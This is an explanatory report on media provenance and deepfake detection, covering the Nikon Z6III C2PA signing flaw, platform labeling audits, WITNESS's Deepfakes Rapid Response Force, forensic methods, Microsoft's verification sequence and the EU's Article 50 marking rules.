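The vulnerability was in the Nikon Z6III's multiple-exposure mode, which can combine a new exposure with an earlier picture from the memory card. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that Horshack supplied a picture from a second Z6III on which he had not turned on C2PA, and the first camera signed the result as its own. He later got it to sign an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airplane. He did both without stealing the camera's key or breaking its cryptography.

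Nikon confirmed a problem on September 4 and suspended the service. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the suspension stopped Nikon from issuing certificates to new users, but cameras that already had one could still sign images. Later that month, Nikon emailed users that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued. Honest photographers also lost their proof of provenance, because the revoked certificates included those behind genuine photographs as well as fakes.

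Revocation works only if verification software checks for it, and the available tools did not do so by default. When Horshack forced the tools to check, his fake images failed verification, as they should have. He told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could, since other organizations controlled the tools.

Golaszewski and colleagues, who date the revocation to November 2025, found the problem still unsolved in 2026. Adobe's checking tool reported the signature on the pug image as valid and another approved tool reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

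The C2PA standard makes revocation checks optional to protect privacy, since asking an issuer about a certificate can reveal which picture someone is viewing. Golaszewski and colleagues recommend letting software download a list of all revoked certificates instead, which would reveal less, but the standard forbids such lists. Their recommendation seems right, because a forger can keep using a compromised certificate if viewers never learn that it was compromised.

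Nikon's signing service was still disabled in August 2026, according to Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026).

A camera without Nikon's bug can still sign a photograph of a screen. The manifest would correctly record that the camera took the picture, but viewers might assume that the scene on the screen was real. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* is meant to prevent this by checking whether the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, the service covers still images but not video.

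### Security levels for signing products

A manifest from a well-protected phone deserves more trust than one from a program its user can modify. Young and colleagues point out that the owner of a personal computer can usually alter any software on it, including the software that writes and signs manifests. A conventional offline camera has similar weaknesses unless its maker builds in secure hardware. A generator that signs images on its company's servers is easier to protect.

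Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, released in January 2026, lets certificates reflect these differences. C2PA's conformance program, which approves products, has two assurance levels. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that a higher level means more confidence that a product's claims reflect its intended behavior. The issuer writes the level into the certificate, where checking software can read it. A product's design sets the highest level it can have, but an individual copy may receive a lower one.

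Google's Pixel 10 camera app had already reached Level 2 in September 2025. Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, describe what Google verifies before it issues a certificate to a phone:

- The request comes from a genuine phone running an approved version of Android, and Google can see how recent its security updates are.
- The real camera app made the request.
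- A tamper-resistant chip in the phone created the signing key and stores it.

These measures make it much harder to steal a key or run a fake camera app. They might not have prevented the Nikon incident, in which the camera's own software signed the wrong picture. The Pixel 10 Pro also left a photo's location open to alteration, despite having the highest assurance level.

Golaszewski and colleagues add that C2PA approves products largely on their makers' own descriptions, without testing them or examining their source code. The levels also do little for the public if checking tools don't show them. In January 2026, Young and colleagues wrote that there was still no guidance on how the levels should affect what viewers see.

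### How many records reach the viewer

Platforms often remove manifests when they process uploads. The newest audit is by Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, who made 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, using ten popular AI tools. Fifteen of the files carried a machine-readable sign of AI origin, and six of the ten tools attached verifiable C2PA manifests. On September 21, 2026, the researchers uploaded the files to four platforms. A day later they counted the labels that the platforms had added automatically:

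| Platform | Uploads labeled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |
| All four | 36 of 59 | 61% |

TikTok says it uses C2PA data to detect AI content, yet it labeled none of the three files from OpenAI and Runway, all of which had verifiable manifests. YouTube did not label OpenAI's video but labeled one from Luma that had only a visible watermark. Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, where viewers have to click to find them.

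An earlier 2026 audit by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite, found labels on about half of uploads to YouTube, a third of those to TikTok and 14% of those to Instagram. Platforms may have improved since then, but the two audits used different sets of generators. The newer audit also used a single prompt, so its exact percentages could easily change with other content.

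Labeling was less common on posts by ordinary users. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 500 posts, most found by searching for topics such as war and elections. Only 33% of those they identified as deepfakes had a platform label. They identified the deepfakes by eye, so the true share is uncertain.

The researchers also downloaded the files they had uploaded. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently added a C2PA record of its own AI label to downloads. Someone who saves an AI image from another platform and reposts it may therefore share a file with no manifest, without meaning to hide anything.

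Platforms may strip manifests to reduce storage costs. The blogger Sean Goedecke points out that a manifest adds tens or hundreds of kilobytes to a file, which is expensive for a platform that stores billions of files. C2PA's remedy for stripping is to keep a copy of the manifest online and link it to the picture through a watermark or fingerprint (a compact code computed from the picture), so that software can still find it. In the audit, SynthID watermarks survived uploads that removed metadata, which gives some support to this approach.

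Young and colleagues describe a California law that, from January 2027, will require large platforms to keep provenance data where technically feasible and let users inspect it.

Manifests are rare even on news sites. *C2PA content credentials*, by IPTC, a technical standards body for the news industry, reports a survey of 6,845 images, mostly from news sites, up to July 1, 2026. Only 15 images, or 0.22%, had a manifest, and four of those were on IPTC's own website. Thirteen of the manifests were valid, one had an expired certificate, and one was in a file that was altered after signing, which often happens when a website recompresses its images.

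The signers were OpenAI, IPTC, Adobe and the design company Canva. None was a camera maker, so these records did little to help readers tell which news photographs came from a camera.

### Should people distrust files without records?

The main objection to signed records is that they could make people distrust genuine files that lack them. Someone filming police violence might have a phone too old to sign the video, or might turn off signing for fear of being traced. A messaging app could strip the record before the video reaches a newsroom. If viewers come to expect a signed record, officials could dismiss the video because it has none.

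In its explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without Content Credentials. It says that signing is optional, that it does not want a "two-tier media ecosystem", and that nobody should judge a file purely by whether it has a manifest.

Google's approach is harder to reconcile with that reply. Lynch and Hanna propose sorting media into files with verifiable proof of how they were made and files without it. They argue that labeling only AI content is misleading because people then assume that everything unlabeled is real. Their concern is reasonable, but their alternative also creates two tiers, and it would put an honest photographer with an older camera in the lower one.

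How suspicious a missing manifest should be depends on how many genuine files have one. Take the platform with 98,000 genuine files and 2,000 fakes, and assume that none of the fakes has a valid manifest:

| Genuine files with a manifest | Genuine files without one | Share of files without a manifest that are fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 97,784 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 9,800 | 17% |
| 99% | 980 | 67% |

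At the rate IPTC found, a missing manifest is almost no evidence of fakery. Even if 90% of genuine files had manifests, about five out of six files without one would still be genuine. C2PA's advice is therefore sound for now, but would become less convincing if nearly everyone signed their files. People without manifests would then face much more suspicion, including some of the people least able to sign safely.

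The table also assumes that forgers can't get valid manifests, which the Nikon incident disproved. If half the fakes had them, the share in the bottom row would fall from 67% to about 51%.

Signing can also protect people with genuine footage. Young and colleagues argue that a digital signature on the original file is the only trustworthy defense against a claim that real footage is fake. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organization that removes the name of the person who filmed a video while keeping a verifiable record. Signing helps only people who have the right equipment and whose record survives until someone checks it. For everyone else, Young and colleagues recommend public education and more research on how tools display provenance, so that viewers don't treat a missing record as a sign of forgery.

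## Disputed photographs, video and audio: automated detectors and forensic examiners

Many disputed recordings reach a newsroom with no watermark and no signed record, so someone has to judge them from the picture or sound itself. The platform in the worked example could send such files to an examiner who was almost always right, but real examiners often work on short, noisy copies of copies, and sometimes they can't reach a verdict.

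One of the better-documented groups of examiners is the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which the human-rights organization WITNESS launched in March 2023.

### Who gets an examiner, and how often the tools fail

The Force connects journalists and fact-checkers with media forensics specialists. According to WITNESS's *Our Work on AI*, the Force concentrates on suspected fakes that could contribute to violence or affect democracy and human rights. Human-rights groups can also submit files.

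In 2024 the Force had 15 teams and about 40 experts, according to *How to Identify and Investigate AI Audio Deepfakes*, a guide from the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN). Some teams specialize in images, video or sound, and others contribute local knowledge. Newsrooms with few resources can apply for help through an online form. The project's manager, shirin anlen, told GIJN that the Force was less likely to help The New York Times or the Guardian, which have their own investigative staff.

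The Force analyzed dozens of clips in its pilot project and investigated six in depth. WITNESS promises "timely" analysis but does not give a typical turnaround time.

WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED* summarizes about two years of cases as percentages, without giving the total number of cases. Audio made up 64% of them, video 31% and images 5%. In 36% of cases, some of the most advanced detection tools failed to give reliable results, for reasons such as heavy compression or unrepresentative training data. The overview doesn't separately give the share of cases that ended without an answer. In 33% of cases, the experts also used other methods, such as examining metadata or tracking related accounts, and these sometimes resolved the case.

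The 36% figure probably overstates how often the tools would fail on ordinary files, because the Force takes on some of the hardest cases. It could also understate the problem of poor quality, since experts sometimes decline a file. *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025) describes one video, supposedly showing the president of the Philippines snorting cocaine, that was too poor in quality for the detection tools to be of any use.

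### Two recordings from Tamil Nadu

Rest of World's *An Indian politician says scandalous audio clips are AI deepfakes* (2023) describes one case in unusual detail. In April 2023 K. Annamalai, a party leader in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, released two recordings supposedly of Palanivel Thiagarajan, the state's finance minister, who belonged to a rival party. In the first, a noisy 26-second clip, the speaker accuses members of his party of illegally amassing $3.6 billion. In the second, a much clearer 56-second clip, he disparages his party and praises Annamalai's.

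Thiagarajan called the first clip "machine-generated" and later accused his opponents of releasing "fabricated audios". Rest of World sent both clips to the Force, and three teams tested them independently:

| Team | Method | First clip | Second clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMedia, a detection company | Listening, then its own detector | Inconclusive because of noise | Authentic, with 87% confidence |
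| University of Naples Federico II | Comparison with 50 minutes of Thiagarajan's speeches | Matched at first, then diverged, possibly because of noise | Authentic throughout |
| Reality Defender, a detection company | Detection models and listening | Very likely fake | Likely authentic |

The agreement on the second clip is good evidence, partly because the teams did not all use the same method. The Naples team measured how closely the voice matched known recordings of Thiagarajan, while the two companies looked for signs of voice generation. A fake without those signs could still have failed the Naples team's comparison.

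The first clip remains unresolved. Reality Defender thought words were missing because a voice converter had failed to pronounce them, and Thiagarajan cited similar distortions as evidence of a fake. But a bad microphone can distort genuine speech too. The noise affected all three teams, so a fourth opinion on the same file might not have helped much, whereas a better copy of the recording would have.

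DeepMedia's chief executive also argued that imitating a southern Indian accent so well would have been extremely difficult with any text-to-speech system then available. Like the Getty's claim about its statue's surface, this argument depends on what forgers could do at the time. It is still reasonable for this clip, which was public in 2023 and so can't have been made with a generator released later, but it would be a poor argument about a clip that appeared today.

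### What examiners look for

A digital camera leaves a pattern in its pictures because some pixels on its sensor are slightly more sensitive to light than others. For each pixel, roughly:

recorded brightness = true brightness × (1 + *k*) + random noise

The deviation *k* stays the same from picture to picture, while the random noise changes. An examiner can estimate the pattern by averaging the noise in many pictures from the same camera. Averaging 100 pictures cuts the random noise to about a tenth. If the disputed photograph contains the same pattern, that camera probably took it. If the pattern is missing from one area, someone may have replaced that area.

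This method requires the camera or other pictures taken with it, and a fact-checker looking at an anonymous post seldom has either. A match also doesn't show what was in front of the lens, so a photograph of an AI image on a screen would pass.

JPEG compression leaves traces too. It divides a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the fine detail in each. If someone pastes part of one JPEG into another and saves the result, the two areas have gone through different sequences of rounding, which software can sometimes detect. Other software looks for unusual fine detail that image generators leave behind. Erokhin and Komendantova caution that an attacker can alter this detail without visibly changing the picture, so it should be only one signal among several.

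Perspective and shadows are easier to explain to a jury or a reader. Lines that are parallel in the real world, such as the edges of a straight road, should meet at a single point when extended across a photograph. For shadows, the examiner draws a line from a point on the shadow through the point on the object that cast it. If there is one light source, all such lines should also meet at a single point. A clear failure suggests that the scene is a composite or a generated image, once the examiner has ruled out lens distortion and a second light. Passing is weaker evidence that the image is authentic, particularly if someone has changed only a small area. *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes two cases of this kind, one involving Nigerian officials at a conference and one involving Ukrainian children holding signs.

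An examiner can check whether a speaker's lips match the sound in a video. For example, a speaker has to close both lips to say "p", "b" or "m". Some software estimates blood flow under the skin from tiny color changes in the face, but Erokhin and Komendantova note that makeup, poor lighting and a low frame rate interfere with these estimates.

When a disputed file contains only audio, examiners can compare the voice with authentic samples. One of the Force's teams, examining a recording attributed to the Bolivian businessman Marcelo Claure, also generated an AI version of his voice and compared that with the recording. This method takes considerable expertise and enough genuine speech to copy, which may not exist for less prominent people.

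An examiner can also investigate the recording's source. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking organization, examined a video in which the journalist Ravish Kumar seemed to make a political claim. A voice detector gave it an authenticity score of 1 out of 100. BOOM then found the original report on Kumar's YouTube channel, and he did not make the claim there. The original is much better evidence than the score, because anyone can compare the two videos and see what changed.

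Checks on source, place and time depend on information outside the file, so they survive almost any amount of compression:

| Method | After a platform re-encodes the file | Against newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Weakened by heavy compression and resizing | Still useful if the examiner has the camera, but a photograph of a screen passes |
| Compression traces and fine detail | Often lost | Weakened, since traces vary by generator |
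| Perspective and shadows | Mostly survive while edges are clear | Weakened as lighting and camera movement become more consistent |
| Match of lips and sound | Survives if the mouth is clear and the timing unchanged | Weakened by models that generate speech and motion together |
| Voice comparison | Weakened by noise and poor sound | Weakened by better cloning |
| Source, place and time | Survive | Still useful, though the available records may be incomplete |

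Wojciak and anlen report a sharp rise in suspected AI videos after the release of Google's Veo 3 and OpenAI's Sora 2. One fake news broadcast about a referendum in Ecuador had consistent lighting, complicated camera movements and believable gestures. Generated videos still break physical laws, for instance in how objects move or collide. Erokhin and Komendantova consider these errors a promising basis for detection, but most research so far has tested the generators and not produced a ready-made forensic tool.

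Filming a screen, like re-encoding, can damage the evidence in a video. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of an Israeli strike on a street in Tehran. Someone had filmed a monitor playing security-camera footage, and this second recording lacked the original metadata and hid traces that detectors need. Many detectors also look mainly for altered faces, so they are little help with footage of an explosion.

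### Automated detectors on unfamiliar material

The laboratory tests that detectors pass usually involve cleaner files. In 2025 anlen and Wojciak cited a recent benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, as highlighting detectors' shortcomings in real-life use. In 2026 Erokhin and Komendantova compared 14 altered-face detectors released between 2018 and 2022, all trained on the same standard collection of fakes. The widely used detector Xception had an average AUROC of 0.945 on similar material but 0.772 on other collections. The best of the 14 reached only 0.788 on those.

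For anyone who needs few false positives, the drop is worse than it looks. If the scores of real and fake faces follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.945 catches about 47% of fakes at a 1% false-positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.772 catches about 10%.

Newer detectors may do better. Young and colleagues, at Microsoft, speculate, based on their team's analyses, that accuracy could be around 95% or higher for images and videos from known generators if nobody has tried to fool the detector. They add that fake audio is harder to detect because languages, accents and recording quality vary so much. This is a problem for the Force, since most of its cases are audio.

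For off-the-shelf image detectors, they cite 2025 research that found precision below 70% on difficult test sets. Precision is the share of flags that are right, so it isn't directly comparable with 95% accuracy and depends on the base rate. On the platform where 2% of files are synthetic, both would look much worse:

| Performance in the test | Share of flags that would be right on the platform |
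|---|---|
| 95% of fakes and 95% of genuine files classified correctly | 28% |
| 70% precision, with equal numbers of fake and genuine images | 5% |

These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same on the platform's files, but routine editing can set off a detector. A video used as evidence against protesters in the country of Georgia had blurred areas and a red circle highlighting part of the scene, and a detection tool flagged it as AI-manipulated. The Force's experts recognized the additions as ordinary editing that was not meant to deceive, but a court relying on the tool alone might have concluded otherwise.

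Public tools can also contradict each other. *Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a viral picture of Mexico's President López Obrador with the drug trafficker El Chapo. Investigators suspected that one of its two versions was the original and the other a manipulated copy. Public detectors gave conflicting and inconclusive results, but more advanced tools settled the question with high confidence, so the problem in this case was who had access to good tools.

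Other cases were difficult for specialists too. Some tools could not analyze a recording attributed to a former Cambodian prime minister because they did not support Khmer. Tools also performed poorly on a walkie-talkie recording from Sudan because their training data had not included that kind of sound. The analysts reported low confidence.

A human examiner does not always provide an independent check. Wojciak and anlen report that when experts did not know the language or local context, they had to rely solely on the tools and could not spot likely errors. Some experts also chose not to watch extremely graphic footage from a human-rights group. Fortunately, several tools agreed on that footage. When an examiner only passes on a detector's result, the human review repeats the detector's errors and adds expense.

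### Training a detector on attacks

Someone who wants a fake to pass as real can make small changes to fool a particular detector, just as the makers of "humanizers" target text detectors. Young and colleagues cite research on detectors set to produce few false positives, in which sophisticated attacks often cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases to below 30%.

Developers can defend a detector by attacking it themselves and adding the altered images to its training data. In Microsoft's experiments, this cut the success rate of black-box attacks, which require no knowledge of a detector's inner workings, from 41% to 2%.

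That is a large improvement, and a company can make it without changing the files people upload. But the figure comes from a footnote with few details, and it doesn't show how the detector would fare against a new kind of attack. Similarly, drilling ceramics in less obvious places exposed inserts of old clay but not irradiation. Young and colleagues rightly claim only that retraining should help prevent less sophisticated attacks. They also recommend hiding confidence scores and limiting queries, for the same reasons as with watermark detectors.

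### Why a better detector's mistakes can do more harm

As a detector improves, people trust its results more, so its remaining mistakes, especially the fakes it misses, are the ones people are most likely to believe. Young and colleagues call this a paradox.

Suppose a weak detector misses 500 of the platform's 2,000 fakes, but editors know it is weak and accept only 10% of those files on its word. They accept 50 fakes. A better detector misses only 100, but editors now trust it enough to accept 90% of them. They accept 90 fakes, although the detector makes a fifth as many mistakes. (All these figures are invented.)

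This doesn't mean that platforms should prefer weak detectors. If editors accepted only 40% of the fakes that the better detector missed, the number of accepted fakes would fall to 40. The outcome depends on whether editors' trust in a detector grows faster than its accuracy. The Microsoft report argues that this can happen but doesn't measure it.

The antiquities trade offers some support. The British Museum's mistaken letter about the Assyrian reliefs helped the Greenhalghs much more than a similar letter from an unknown dealer would have, because the museum's opinion carried so much weight.

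### Genuine recordings that people call fake

Detection also matters to people with genuine recordings. Once everyone knows that AI can imitate a voice, a politician can dismiss an embarrassing recording as fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend". Thiagarajan's second clip is a likely example, since all three teams judged it authentic.

In Ghana, a vice-presidential candidate dismissed a video of himself making controversial promises as a deepfake. anlen points out that the video showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, and that there was footage from several camera angles. In her view, AI at the time could hardly have faked all this. Recordings by different people would remain useful evidence even if generators improved, because the people who filmed them could hand over the original files and describe what they saw.

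Someone can also use an accurate detector to discredit a genuine photograph. In the reversal attack that Young and colleagues describe, the attacker feeds the photograph into an image generator to make a close copy. A detector identifies the copy as synthetic, and the attacker presents this result as proof that the original is fake. Improving the detector's accuracy would not help, because it is already right about the copy. A viewer would have to notice that the tested file was not the disputed one.

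According to Wojciak and anlen, false claims that authentic content is AI-generated are rising even faster than AI manipulation. They don't give counts, and a group that receives disputed recordings is likely to see many such claims. Their cases give good support to their other point, that showing a recording is authentic is much harder than showing it is fake. One clear trace of generation can expose a fake, but a detector that finds no traces may just have missed them.

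A recording with no AI in it can still be deceptive, because a human impersonator would pass every test for AI. Georgian fact-checkers asked the Force about a leaked call in which a clergyman, Dorote Yurashvili, seemed to withdraw his support for protests. They wanted to know whether AI had generated the voice and whether the speaker was really Yurashvili. In another case, a native Spanish-speaking linguist examined the grammar and rhythm of speech in a recording of the former Bolivian president Evo Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic.

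Courts face both kinds of deception. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Meta have warned of the threat deepfakes pose to US courts, where judges are considering changes to the rules of evidence. Few cases have come to light. If fakes are rare in court, most recordings that a moderately accurate detector flags will be genuine. But the number of known cases may be low partly because some fakes went unnoticed.

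### Too many files, and too few examiners

Making a fake takes far less work than examining one. The man who made a robocall in Joe Biden's voice before the 2024 New Hampshire primary told NBC News that it took him less than 20 minutes and cost $1, as GIJN reports. A thorough examination may involve several teams, authentic voice samples and someone who knows the local dialect.

The volume is also growing. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect*. His estimate is rough and covers more than the hard cases an examiner would see. Jornal de Brasília's *Deepfakes dominam publicações com IA nas eleições, aponta Lupa* (2026) reports a more concrete count from Brazil's 2026 election, where a monitoring project analyzed 920 items that used AI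 and classified 554 as deepfakes. Most of the posts lacked the label that election rules required.

Suppose the Force's 15 teams had received all 920 items. If three teams had examined each one, as in the Tamil Nadu case, and every team had finished one examination a day, the work would have taken 184 days. This pace is hypothetical, but a much faster one would still be too slow for the last week of a campaign. In Slovakia, a fake recording of an opposition leader appeared just before a legally required two-day campaign silence, which limited how much the media could debunk it.

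Most of those 920 items didn't need 40 international experts, since the monitoring project had already dealt with them. Fact-checkers can often find the original footage or hear that a voice is wrong. When StopFake, a Ukrainian organization, played a crude imitation of Biden to native speakers of American English, the listeners immediately noticed the odd pronunciation of words such as "patriot". Examiners are most useful for the few recordings that could do serious harm and whose authenticity is still uncertain after such checks.

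Erokhin and Komendantova suggest screening every upload first with small, fast detectors, though they acknowledge that these are less accurate and adapt poorly to unfamiliar fakes. Larger systems that compare sound and picture need more computing power, so a platform would run them only on selected files.

A human examiner sees a file only if someone refers it. In India, the public can send suspicious audio and video directly to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit through a WhatsApp tipline. The unit opened in March 2024, less than a month before voting began in the national election (World Economic Forum, 2024). Fact-checkers such as BOOM also consult it. The Force generally works through journalists, fact-checkers and human-rights groups, so an ordinary person would first have to persuade one of them to take up a disputed recording.

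WITNESS calls the difference in access a "detection equity gap". Large newspapers can employ investigators, while a local station may have only a free detector that was not trained on its language. The Force was set up partly to narrow this gap. WITNESS reports that 30% of its cases came from Africa, 28% each from Asia and Europe, and 14% from Latin America. But the Force's capacity is limited, and in its *Expression of interest*, a form for prospective members, WITNESS made expansion conditional on money and its partners' time.

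In September 2026, WITNESS launched its first regional version of the Force, in Brazil, ahead of the October election. It brings together Brazilian fact-checkers and forensic experts, according to WITNESS's *News and Events*. Local examiners should be better at recognizing accents, places and public figures, which international teams have found difficult. They still face a large volume of fakes. Earlier in the year, the Brazilian fact-checking organization Aos Fatos had found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters discussing two presidential candidates, which had already gained millions of views.

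## Rules for combining the signals: Microsoft's decision sequence and the EU's marking requirements

A platform that can read a file's manifest, watermark and fingerprint still has to decide which to check first and what to do when they disagree. Young and colleagues propose an order for the checks in their January 2026 report for Microsoft. The European Union has concentrated on an earlier step, requiring AI companies to put machine-readable signals into their output and to give people a way to detect them.

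### The 60 combinations

Young and colleagues assume favorable conditions. A company such as Microsoft generates an image on its own secure servers, signs a manifest, adds a watermark and computes a fingerprint, a short code that similar-looking files share. It also stores a copy of the manifest in a database, indexed by the watermark's ID number and the fingerprint. If someone strips the manifest from the file, checking software can look up the stored copy.

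The manifest check has three possible results, and the watermark and fingerprint checks have five each, including errors such as being unable to reach a detector. Multiplying these gives 75 combinations, of which the report lists 60 and assigns each a confidence level:

| Manifest | High | Low | Lowest | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| Present, but does not match the file | 2 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
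| Present and matches the file | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

High confidence means that neither the file nor the signer's statements about it have changed since signing. An AI-generated image with an accurate manifest qualifies, so high confidence does not show that a picture is real.

A third of the combinations give high confidence, but far fewer than a third of real files would produce one of them. Young and colleagues expect the checks to be inconclusive for most files until manifests become more common, and IPTC found manifests on only 0.22% of the images it surveyed. The list has no error rates because it comes from reasoning about possible attacks and errors, not from running files through the checks.

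### Three files

Suppose a company's image generator makes a picture of a flooded street, and a user emails the original file to a newsroom. The newsroom's software finds the manifest, confirms that a trusted signer signed it, and recomputes the image's hash. The hash matches, so the software displays the manifest, which discloses that AI made the picture, without checking the watermark or the fingerprint. The same steps apply to all 16 combinations in the bottom row of the table.

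If someone removes the manifest but leaves the image data untouched, the software uses the watermark's ID to find the stored manifest and compares its hash with the file's. The hashes match, so the result is again high confidence. This method also works if someone has attached a manifest that doesn't match the file, and it accounts for the other four high-confidence combinations.

The second route requires unaltered image data, because any change to the data changes the hash. If a social media platform strips the manifest and recompresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hashes will differ and confidence will fall to low. The route therefore probably fails for many pictures people see online.

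A third picture of the flood has no manifest, no detectable watermark and no matching fingerprint, so the sequence ends without a conclusion. The report's note on this combination suggests that someone probably removed the watermark, and recommends human review. That guess is reasonable only if the file once had a watermark. On an ordinary platform, the picture could equally be a photograph from an old phone or the output of an open model that never added one. If the platform with 100,000 files sent every such file to its $200 examiner, it would spend nearly as much as if it examined everything.

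### Why the sequence stops at a valid manifest

The hash comparison almost never produces a match by chance, whereas a watermark detector sometimes makes mistakes and a fingerprint can match the wrong picture. Young and colleagues therefore see no need for the weaker checks once the strongest has succeeded. Microsoft also has a stake in manifests. According to its *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the company built an early prototype in 2019 and co-founded C2PA in 2021. But the technical argument is sound for determining whether a file has changed since signing.

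A valid signature doesn't settle whether the signer told the truth, but a watermark can provide evidence. For example, Nemecek and colleagues attached a misleading manifest to watermarked AI images, describing them as human-edited. Microsoft's sequence would have rejected their files because the team's homemade certificate was not on a trusted list. With a trusted certificate, the manifest would have passed, and the software would have displayed it without reading the watermark that contradicted it.

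None of the 60 combinations covers this conflict, in which a file has a valid manifest and a watermark that leads to a record for a different file. Two combinations have a valid manifest and a fingerprint that leads to a non-matching record, and both still count as high confidence. That is defensible because similar pictures can share a fingerprint, but it would be less defensible for a watermark with its own ID. Young and colleagues say their list is not exhaustive.

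Microsoft also considers a more careful forger, who strips the manifest and watermark from an AI image and uses a stolen certificate to sign a claim that a camera took it. A checker can reject the image if someone has reported the theft and the list of trusted signers is up to date. Microsoft acknowledges that otherwise even a strict checker may display the false claim. It considers high confidence unattainable for conventional offline cameras.

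A platform could improve the sequence by reading the watermark even when the manifest is valid, and escalating any file where the two conflict. At the 0.1% false-positive rate in Google's tests of SynthID-O, this would wrongly escalate at most 98 of the platform's 98,000 genuine files, and examining those 98 would cost $19,600. The check would catch only forgers who left a watermark in place, as some would. Young and colleagues suggest research on a related check, which would compare the manifest attached to a file with records held elsewhere.

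### Why fingerprints are for specialists

A simple fingerprinting program might shrink a picture to an 8-by-8 grid and record whether each square is lighter or darker than average. The resulting 64-bit code usually stays the same when the picture is resized or converted to another file format, so fingerprints are good at finding copies. Companies use them to find known child abuse images and copyrighted videos.

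That tolerance of small changes also causes mistakes. Someone could change the words on a protester's sign without altering the fingerprint, so a match does not show that a picture still has the same meaning. Two unrelated pictures can also share a fingerprint, and an attacker can adjust a picture to create a false match.

Accidental matches become more common as the database grows. Google, for example, has watermarked roughly 180 billion images and videos. If two unrelated pictures matched once in a billion comparisons (an invented rate), a search of that many files would return about 180 false matches. A specialist could rule these out by looking at stored thumbnails, though storing them makes the database more expensive. An automatic public tool would have to show the matches to people who might not know how to interpret them.

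Young and colleagues therefore reserve fingerprints for manual investigations in high-risk cases. In their list, a fingerprint match without a usable manifest or watermark provides at most the lowest level of confidence. Fingerprints can still help expose a forged watermark. If someone copies a watermark from one picture to another, its ID leads to the first picture's record, and the fingerprints of the two pictures will probably differ.

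### What to show the public

Young and colleagues recommend that public tools consider displaying only high-confidence results, because people may trust weaker ones too much. In one of their examples, an attacker changes the date in a genuine photograph's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster seems to be happening now. A tool that displays any metadata it finds would show the false date, but one limited to signed records would not.

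Weaker signals can also be worth showing, because a tool that displays only high-confidence results will usually display nothing. Young and colleagues accept that developers must choose between showing a small amount of very reliable information and a larger amount that is less reliable. They think journalists and civil society groups may need the weaker signals because they can weigh them against other evidence.

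They also suggest that public tools might eventually need to show when they cannot establish a file's origin, in case people come to distrust unsigned media. Viewers who see the label "unable to determine" would at least know that the missing record is not evidence of fakery.

There can also be good evidence that AI was involved in making a file even when the file's exact history is uncertain. In the earlier example of a watermark check on the platform's files, 92% of the flags were right. If the platform had recompressed those images, Microsoft's sequence would give them low confidence and might hide the result, even though the watermark was still good evidence of AI use. The result could instead say that the software found an AI watermark but could not determine how the image had changed. Young and colleagues leave detailed user studies to later work, so their report doesn't show whether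 people would understand such a message.

### Reversal attacks with an honest tool

The strongest argument for caution is that an accurate label can be used to discredit a genuine photograph. Young and colleagues describe a reversal attack that needs no forged signature:

1. The attacker opens a genuine photograph in an AI editing tool.
2. He uses its "fill" or "erase" feature to make a trivial change, perhaps to a patch of sky.
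3. The tool watermarks and signs the result, with a manifest that correctly records that AI modified part of the image.
4. A checker that reads only the watermark labels the photograph as AI-generated or AI-modified.

The label is accurate if it says "modified", but viewers may conclude that the event never happened.

The main remedy Young and colleagues recommend is displaying the edited region and, where possible, a thumbnail of the original, so that people can see that AI altered the sky and not the crowd. They also want platforms to let users download the full manifest, and C2PA to develop consistent ways of displaying it. In their examples, LinkedIn automatically displayed a provenance icon on a signed AI image, while labels for the same image on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube depended on the uploader declaring that AI had made it.

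These remedies work only if the manifest reaches the viewer. An attacker can strip it and recompress the image, leaving a watermark that shows that AI was used but not what it did. Microsoft's rule would then withhold the watermark result from the public, whereas Google's public website would report it.

Young and colleagues propose that photographers could protect themselves by signing their originals and storing the manifests in a shared database. A checker could then recover the earlier, dated record of the unedited photograph, though no such shared system exists yet.

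### What the EU requires, and from when

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark their output in a machine-readable form and make it detectable. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), a provider that adds a watermark but offers no way to detect it has not complied.

The duty also covers content that mixes human and AI work. A genuine photograph needs a mark if AI has altered it beyond standard editing. The rule will therefore produce some accurate but potentially misleading marks, which reversal attacks depend on. The guidelines exempt source code, very short outputs such as single words, and messages sent only between machines.

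The requirement took effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus (Council of the European Union, 2026), gave systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to comply. Mistral published its new text watermark that day. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

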